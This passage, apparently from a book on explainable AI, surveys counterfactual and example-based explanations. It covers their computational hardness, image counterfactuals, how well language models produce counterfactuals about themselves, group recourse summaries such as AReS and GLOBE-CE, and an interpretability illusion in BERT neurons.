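A counterfactual search may have to explore a huge number of possible changes to the input, although it doesn't have to rank stored cases. The difficulty depends on both the model and the distance measure. For a linear model, the counterfactual follows directly from the coefficients, as it did for the loan model.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this difficulty for classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest stored cases. Suppose the small branch copied the decision from the closer of its two files, P (income 41, debt 14, refused) and Q (income 50, debt 10, approved). The points equally far from P and Q form a straight line. The applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 is closer to P and is refused. The nearest point on the line has an income of about 43.9 and a debt of about 8.3.

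Euclidean distance still produces flat boundaries when there are more stored cases. For a single-neighbour classifier, the program takes each approved case in turn, finds the point closest to the query that is nearer to that case than to any refused one, and keeps the closest of these points. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the data. But the power rises with k, the number of neighbours, and Barceló and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable.

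With Manhattan distance, the boundaries are no longer flat and finding the closest counterfactual becomes NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is also NP-complete for yes/no features when distance is the number of features that differ. Wachter and colleagues recommended Manhattan distance, which makes the closest counterfactual much harder to find for this kind of classifier.

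Solvers can still often find explanations in a practical amount of time. In tests with k = 1 on a laptop, Barceló and colleagues found that this was true for hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored cases, although their introduction gives a figure of thousands of cases in under two minutes. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 black-or-white pixels in a handwritten 4 changed its classification to 9. An encoding for logic solvers needed a separate condition for every pair of cases from opposite classes, so 500 approved and 500 refused cases would require 250,000 conditions. Integer programming scaled better, though its solver used eight processor threads and the logic solver used only one.

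Finding the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction is harder for neural networks than for linear models. Many networks are built from units that either output zero or pass on a weighted sum. If we fix which units output zero, the network becomes linear and the search is easy, but 1,000 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proved that, when the features are yes or no, the problem is NP-complete for these networks but can be solved in polynomial time for linear models and decision trees. In practice, programs usually use step-by-step searches such as gradient descent.

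### Why small changes to a photograph are invisible

For photographs, finding the closest counterfactual can be easy, but the answer usually looks identical to the original. Take a linear classifier of images with 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and an image that is 10 points short of a different decision. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.001 and lowering every other pixel by 0.001 adds

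10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The decision changes, although no pixel has moved by more than a thousandth of its range. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small. Moving each pixel by one of the file's 256 brightness levels, which would also be invisible, would shift the score by 39.

The changes work because they all move the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.1.

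The Euclidean length of the coordinated change is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. Turning ten well-chosen pixels from black to white or white to black would also gain 10 points, but that change has a length of 3.2, so a search for the closest image would never return it. Both changes have a Manhattan length of 10. Preferring sparse changes doesn't solve the problem, because ten scattered specks explain little more than invisible noise does. Poché and colleagues reproduce an illustration by Kenny and Keane in which the smallest edit to an image makes no visible difference, while a counterfactual designed to be plausible looks different from the original.

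One response is to train the classifier to resist small changes in its input. Poché and colleagues note that the methods used to attack models can produce interpretable counterfactuals when the model is robust. But this training changes the model that needed explaining and can make it less accurate, as it did in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests.

### Using an image generator

Another response is to search only among realistic pictures. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. To make a counterfactual, a program can add noise to the original photograph until some of its detail is lost, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise. At each step, the program uses the classifier's gradient to move the picture towards the other decision and a distance penalty to keep it near the original.

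The diffusion model learned from real photographs, so it tends to remove faint pixel patterns along with the rest of the noise. The remaining changes are more likely to be ones a person can see, such as a different beak or a stripe on a wing. The picture can hardly change if there is too little noise, and it may show a different bird on a different branch if there is too much.

This takes a lot of computation, because every step runs the generator and usually the classifier as well. If a step took a tenth of a second, a hundred steps would take 10 seconds, and counterfactuals for ten thousand photographs would take more than a day.

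The more serious objection is that the generator now influences the explanation. If most wolves in the generator's training photographs stood in snow, a counterfactual for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow might turn a dog into a wolf by lengthening the muzzle, thickening the fur and adding snow. All three changes look reasonable, but only the snow affected the classifier's decision. As with ProDG, the pictures can also fail to show a flaw if the generator rarely produces the feature the classifier relies on.

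As a partial check, someone can undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier to see whether undoing each one reverses the decision. This identifies which changes in the picture mattered, but it can't reveal a change that the generator was unable to draw.

### Language models and their own counterfactuals

The number of possible changes is also a problem for text. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are a million ways to replace one word in a 20-word sentence and about 475 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results are nonsense. One shortcut is to prompt the language model that gave an answer to write the altered text, since it can produce fluent sentences without a search.

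Such a counterfactual is valid only if the model gives the new answer when the altered text is entered as a fresh input. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tested this with seven models in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a school problem about the weight of a box of sweets. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed a starting weight of 2 pounds to 3. It then answered 26 to the revised problem instead of 25. The correct answer was 22.

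Most of the models produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time on school mathematics. The rate rose significantly if the earlier conversation stayed in the model's context when it answered the revised problem. That conversation contained the target answer, so a fair test has to present the revised problem in a new one.

Larger models seem to be better at writing counterfactuals that change their own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on two tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The smallest models' counterfactuals changed their answers 4% to 51% of the time, depending on the task and model family, and the largest models' did so 87% to 94% of the time. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had written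 that smaller models tended to do better, but on two of their datasets the larger version did better in four of six comparisons.

A valid counterfactual can still explain little about the decision. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience, and the altered version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any model would change its answer, and the reader doesn't learn whether replacing "dull" alone would have been enough. They measured how much of the original text survived, but not whether a smaller edit would have changed the answer.

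Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, could check this because they used questions with only two to four features. They asked seven language models about every combination of features, such as every pairing of age and education level when predicting income, so they knew the closest counterfactual for each case. They then asked the models for counterfactuals, with and without an instruction to make the smallest change. The table shows the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Overshoot, measured only for valid answers, is how much farther away the model's counterfactual is than the closest one, as a percentage of the greatest distance between any two cases.

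| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual: overshoot | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Any counterfactual: exactly the closest | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: overshoot | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Smallest change: exactly the closest | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Without the instruction, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but many were extreme. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. With the instruction, only about 40% of its counterfactuals were valid, because the changes were usually too small. Across all seven models, the share of counterfactuals that were exactly the closest rose from 2.9% to 14.9% with the instruction.

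In a separate test, o3 always identified which of four cases was closest to a given one, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures. Unstable answers don't explain them either, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under 50 rewordings of the question. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model and found no attempt to predict the model's own answer. The traces often described the decision as if some other model would make it. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

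These studies tested older, weaker models, so current ones may do better. A program can also avoid relying on a model's self-knowledge. *Macro* (2026) samples several counterfactuals, runs the model on each one, and ranks them by whether the answer changed and how little of the text changed. This always yields a valid counterfactual if at least one of the samples is valid. However, it requires an extra run of the model for each distinct sample, and the samples may not include the closest counterfactual.

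### Reading a case with hundreds of features

Barceló and colleagues argue that nearest neighbours can be impractical as explanations when each case has hundreds or thousands of features of unclear importance. Suppose a hospital compares patients on 400 independent yes/no features, each as likely to be yes as no. Two random patients differ on about 200 of them. Even the nearest of 10,000 stored patients differs from a new patient on about 160, and a doctor cannot tell from the stored record which of those differences matter. Real features are related, so the nearest patient would differ on fewer, but a stored case will rarely differ from the query in only a few decisive facts.

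Showing more neighbours makes the explanation longer to read, since three of these patients' records together contain 1,200 values. A sparse counterfactual is much easier to read because it lists only the features that changed.

Another way to shorten a case is to show only a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. For a loan applicant who earns 28, income alone is a sufficient reason for refusal, because even with no debt the score would be only 28. For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 10, neither feature is sufficient alone.

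For nearest-neighbour classifiers, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard under every distance that Barceló and colleagues considered. Finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is easier, and takes polynomial time with Euclidean distance or when the classifier uses a single neighbour. However, such a reason isn't always the smallest. In an example with three yes/no features, the third is sufficient alone, but so are the first two together, so a program that started by dropping the third would return the first two.

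Programs can also shorten a case by highlighting the features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, but the explanation is then harder to check than a plain case.

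## Why examples give a weak picture of the whole model

Even a case that is cheap to find and easy to read shows only what the model does with one input. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats everybody has to generalise, and there is a simple argument that a few cases are a poor basis for this:

1. A case shows the model's decision on one input.
2. To predict the decision on any other input, a person has to extend the pattern in the cases they have seen.
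3. Many different models agree on those cases and disagree elsewhere.
4. So a few cases don't determine the model.

The loan model illustrates the third premise. The rule "approve anyone who owes less than 8" gives the right decision for the query and for cases A to D, although it ignores income. Adding Q, who earned 50, owed 10 and got the loan, rules it out. But the rule "approve anyone who earns at least 45 and owes at most 10" fits all six cases, yet it refuses someone who earns 30 and owes nothing, whom the real model approves.

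### Counting the rules that remain

Five yes/no features allow 2⁵ = 32 different inputs. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each input, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Ten cases fix the decisions on ten inputs and leave the other 22 open, so 2²² = 4,194,304 rules still fit the ten cases.

For any input that isn't among the ten, exactly half of the remaining rules approve it and half refuse it. Without a further assumption, the ten cases give no information about the other 22. Each extra case halves the number of remaining rules, so it takes all 32 to leave only one.

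The first premise slightly understates what counterfactuals show, because the closest one also shows the model's decision on every input closer to the query. Suppose the closest counterfactual differs from the query in two of the five features. The model must then make the same decision on the query and on all five inputs that differ from it in one feature. Including the counterfactual itself, we know the decision on seven inputs. With 20 features, however, the same kind of explanation shows the decision on only 22 of 1,048,576 inputs.

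### Assuming a type of model

One objection is that real models aren't arbitrary rules. A linear threshold rule, for example, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are "yes", and approves anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. Only 94,572 of the 4.3 billion possible rules on five yes/no features are of this type, about one in 45,000.

Six cases can be enough to identify one of these rules. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who answer yes to all five questions. It shows the auditor one approved applicant and five refused ones, each of whom answered no to just one question, a different one in each case. Changing any single yes to a no turns an approval into a refusal, so it must lower the score, which means all five weights are positive. Every other applicant has at least two noes, so they score lower than one of the five refused applicants and are refused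 too.

But this works only if the auditor knows that the rule is a linear threshold. Otherwise, the six cases leave the model's output undetermined for 26 inputs, so 67,108,864 rules fit. One of those rules also approves people who answer no to everything. An auditor who assumed a threshold would be wrong about these people and couldn't detect the error from the six cases. Real models can be this irregular. Cheon and colleagues' credit model would approve a borrower at 66% of their credit limit but not at 55%.

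The six cases were also carefully chosen. Ten applicants picked at random from the 32 would include the approved one only 31% of the time. Otherwise all ten would be refusals, which fit the rule "refuse everybody". The lender could pick the six cases because it already knew the rule. An auditor who doesn't know it can run the model on inputs of their own choice, but each answer can at best halve the number of possible rules. Some of the 94,572 possible rules would take at least 17 answers to identify, more than half of the 32 inputs.

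The rule "refuse everybody" is right about 31 of the 32 inputs here, but wrong about the only applicant who gets a loan. Predicting most decisions without knowing the exact rule is therefore reasonable for some of an auditor's purposes, but not for finding out who gets a loan.

### Reasons for one input and reasons for a class

Some explanations describe a whole class of inputs instead of a single one. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) work out which kinds are possible. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

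| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Counterfactuals can be divided into two forms. A necessary reason is a part of the input without which the decision would have been different, as in "if it hadn't been hot, you wouldn't have gone to the beach". A sufficient reason is a set of values that would have led to a different decision, as in "if it had been mild, you wouldn't have gone to the beach". These two forms divide further into five types.

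| Type | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values shared by every input in the class | Beach: "hot" |
| Local necessary | Values in this input that can't be replaced by any others without changing the decision | Mild and climbing: "mild", or "climbing" |
| Global sufficient | Values that never occur together in the class | Mountain: "hot", or "reading" |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but using only values that this input lacks | Freezing and reading: "hot" |
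| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the decision on this input | Freezing and reading: "skiing" |

The last two rows concern the same day, when the decision is to go to the cinema. Hot weather always rules out the cinema. Liking skiing changes the decision to the mountain on a freezing day, but on a mild day the friend still goes to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce credulous reasons, like the skiing one. Such a reason is correct for the day in question but may be wrong for other days.

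The global types are more informative but harder to obtain. "Hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach, but the mountain and the cinema have none, because neither has a value common to all its days. The loan model has none either if every income counts as a separate value. But all approved applicants earn at least 30, so the lender could create such a reason by recording "earns at least 30" as a yes/no feature. Whether a global reason exists can therefore depend on how the data are coded.

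A credulous reason can be checked with one run of the model, but checking that reading always rules out the mountain requires trying every temperature. With 20 other yes/no features, it could take more than a million runs. For models written as logical formulas over yes/no features, Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking either type of global reason is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

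They also argue that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better than sufficient ones because they are shorter and fewer. For example, "If it hadn't been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather. They draw on earlier research into which explanations people prefer, but didn't test the five types on anyone.

### Four properties that conflict

Amgoud and Cooper define nine properties, which they call axioms, that an explainer might have. They prove that seven combinations are impossible, and one of these contains four properties that an auditor might reasonably want:

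- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: all inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the input doesn't already have.

Removing the hot days from the example shows the conflict. The friend then goes to the cinema on mild days if they like reading or skiing, and on freezing days if they like reading or climbing. Equivalence requires the same explanation for all four inputs. Novelty rules out "mild", "freezing" and all three activities, because each occurs in at least one of the inputs. This leaves only an empty explanation, which violates non-triviality.

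The theorem rules out an explainer that has all four properties for every classifier, but an explainer may have all four for some classifiers. Once the hot days are put back, "hot" is a satisfactory explanation for every trip to the cinema.

The loan model is one of the difficult classifiers because no level of income or debt guarantees approval by itself. Even someone who earns 200 is refused if they owe 100, and even someone with no debt is refused if they earn 20.

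So an explainer for this model must lack at least one of these properties. Ordinary counterfactuals lack equivalence and differ from person to person. Global necessary reasons are not guaranteed to provide an answer. Global sufficient reasons have the first three properties but lack novelty. For example, "with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, you would have been approved" is true for every refused applicant. But the applicant in the running example already owes 10, and another may already earn 60, and neither learns the smallest change that would have been enough.

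### The same advice for many people

Another approach is to find one change that works for many inputs, though not necessarily all. A group counterfactual applies the same feature changes to several similar cases. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reports, as the main finding of its user study, that group counterfactuals helped people learn more about how the system or its subject matter worked.

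In the loan model, "earn 10 more" works for the query, A and D, which all score 20, but fails for C, which scores 11. Its coverage, the share of refused people whose decision changes, is therefore three out of four. "Earn 19 more" covers all four, but all of them must then earn 19 more instead of 10. When a single fixed change applies to everybody, covering the last few people makes that change larger for everyone.

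*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) recommends different changes to different groups. Its method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), produces rules with two levels. The first level describes a group, such as foreign workers, and the second gives advice to people in that group, such as "if your debt is between 10 and 15, reduce it to between 0 and 5". AReS collects common combinations of values in the data, then searches for a short set of rules that covers many people, rarely fails and asks for small changes to features that are easy to change. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules.

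Rawal and Lakkaraju tested three kinds of model on each of three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, the advice changed the decision for more than 78% of refused people. The lowest rate was 39.9%, for a random forest on the German credit data, though the methods that gave individual advice did even worse there.

They also asked people to look for racial bias in a model. Of the ten who saw AReS's rules, nine noticed the bias and seven described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averages of individual advice, two noticed it and none could describe it. But the biased model was itself a set of two-level rules, the type AReS produces, so the summary was unusually likely to match it. In a further test with a neural network, 55.6% of people described the bias correctly from AReS's rules, against 11.1% from the averages. With logistic regression, the figures were 66.7% and 44.4%, and the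 two groups were equally good at noticing the bias. Judging by the percentages, each group in these later tests probably had only nine people.

### One direction and many distances

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, keep the direction of the change the same for everyone but let its size vary. The altered input is

x + kδ

where δ is the shared direction and k is the smallest number that changes the decision for that person. In the loan model, the direction could be "earn more". The query, A and D need 10 more and C needs 19, so the summary covers all four at an average cost of 12.25.

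To find a direction, the program generates many random changes of equal cost and keeps the one that changes the most decisions. It then scales that change up or down for each person. Ley and colleagues also tried sets of three directions. They compared both approaches with AReS and their own faster version of it. The table shows coverage and average cost for neural networks. A cost of 1 means moving a feature by a tenth of its range or changing one category.

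| Data | AReS | Faster AReS | One direction | Three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 51%, cost 2.31 | 64%, cost 1.45 | 66%, cost 1.53 | 70%, cost 1.46 |
| German credit | 73%, cost 1.6 | 72%, cost 1.43 | 85%, cost 1.2 | 90%, cost 1.1 |
| Credit card defaults | 7%, cost 1.0 | 99.8%, cost 4.2 | 98.5%, cost 1.3 | 100%, cost 1.1 |
| Home equity loans | 5%, cost 1.0 | 52%, cost 5.5 | 93%, cost 4.3 | 95%, cost 3.8 |

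AReS seems to require the smallest changes on the last two datasets, but its averages cover only the 5% to 7% of people for whom the changes it recommended worked, and they were probably the easiest to help. It was also slower, taking 101 to 9,999 seconds, compared with 2 to 7 seconds for finding one direction.

Random sampling makes the results somewhat unstable. For an XGBoost model on the German credit data, one direction covered 95% of people in one run, but three directions covered only 83% in another. Adding directions to a set can't reduce its coverage, so the three can't have included the direction that covered 95%.

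A summary with high coverage can still describe the model poorly. "Earn more" covers everyone the loan model refused in this example, but it leaves out debt, which counts double. All these summaries describe ways out of a refusal, so an auditor can't use them to find out which approved applicants were nearly refused.

In a user study, Ley and colleagues asked participants whether each of two models required more effort from one group than another. The first model was a decision tree whose hardest requirement was harder for women than for men. But 90% of the refused women only had to meet a different, easier requirement, so men needed more effort on average. Seven of the eight participants who saw AReS's rules reported a bias, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output described it correctly. That output included the share of people to whom each rule applied,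 which AReS's rules could have included too. The second model was biased against foreign workers. Four of the eight participants in the GLOBE-CE group described this bias correctly, compared with none of the eight in the AReS group.

### Comparing the summaries

Rawal and Lakkaraju found that AReS's advice changed a neural network's decision for 99.4% of refused people in the COMPAS data. Ley and colleagues got 51% on the same data, but they trained their own neural network, used a larger share of the data for training and divided the features into ranges differently. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, warn that differences like these can make one method look better than another when only the set-up has changed. They built a library that runs 14 counterfactual methods, including AReS and GLOBE-CE, under the same conditions on 18 datasets.

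Even the word "coverage" has several meanings. Rawal and Lakkaraju use it for the number of people who receive advice, whether or not the advice works. Ley and colleagues use it for the share whose decision changes. *GCFX* (2026), which explains models that classify graphs, such as molecules, measures how many inputs a small set of counterfactuals can explain within a set distance. By this definition, if case B were the only counterfactual and the limit were 6, it would cover the query and A. Raising the limit to 12 would add C, although the explanation would be the same.

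*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that another method for graphs achieved coverage of 80% to almost 100% on three sets of molecules. On CIFAR-10 photographs converted to graphs, its coverage was 85.9%, compared with 12.6% for the next best global method. The paper also warns that a method with low coverage can appear to need only small changes, as AReS did on the credit card data.

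In *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026) criticise AReS for giving some people several pieces of advice and others none. Their method, SOGAR, sorts refused people with a small decision tree and gives everyone in the same leaf the same advice. For the four refused applicants, the tree could split at an income of 35, with advice to earn 19 more for those at or below it and 10 more for those above. This covers all four at an average cost of 12.25, the same as the shared direction.

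Adding groups can only improve the best available combination of effort and coverage, but it makes the summary longer, and a summary with one group per person no longer summarizes anything. SOGAR limits the size of the tree and finds every best trade-off between effort and failures within that limit, so an auditor can choose among them. Chatzis and colleagues report that SOGAR did better than earlier methods on both measures and recovered a known gender bias in US census data. Its guarantee covers only the trees and changes that the program is allowed to consider, and doesn't hold if the search runs out of time.

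### Examples that seem to show what a neuron means

Researchers also use examples to explain parts of a network. They find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, look for a feature those inputs share, and conclude that the neuron detects that feature. This generalizes from a few extreme cases to every input the network might receive.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how this can go wrong. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and, for each neuron, listed the ten sentences in each dataset that gave it the highest values.

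For neuron 221, the top sentences from a dataset of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, which suggested that the neuron detected song titles. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each list looked convincing but suggested a different meaning.

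Other neurons behaved in the same way. The 25 that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. Pairs of annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random mixtures of the 768 numbers, and only 14% of the lists of random sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning of its own.

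Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, and therefore the most extreme sentences in one dataset differ from those in another. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. People also tend to find patterns, and some annotators found far more than others.

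The neurons still had some meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, which is far more than chance would produce. But a list of top sentences is a poor way to find these trends, because every sentence involves several concepts, and the concepts that the top sentences share may have nothing to do with the neuron.

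One recommendation is to test any proposed meaning of a feature on several datasets. ProDG avoids relying on one collection of real inputs by generating pictures that strongly activate a feature, but these pictures are still extreme cases. Inputs that activate the feature only moderately would be a better test, since most of the inputs a network receives are not extreme.
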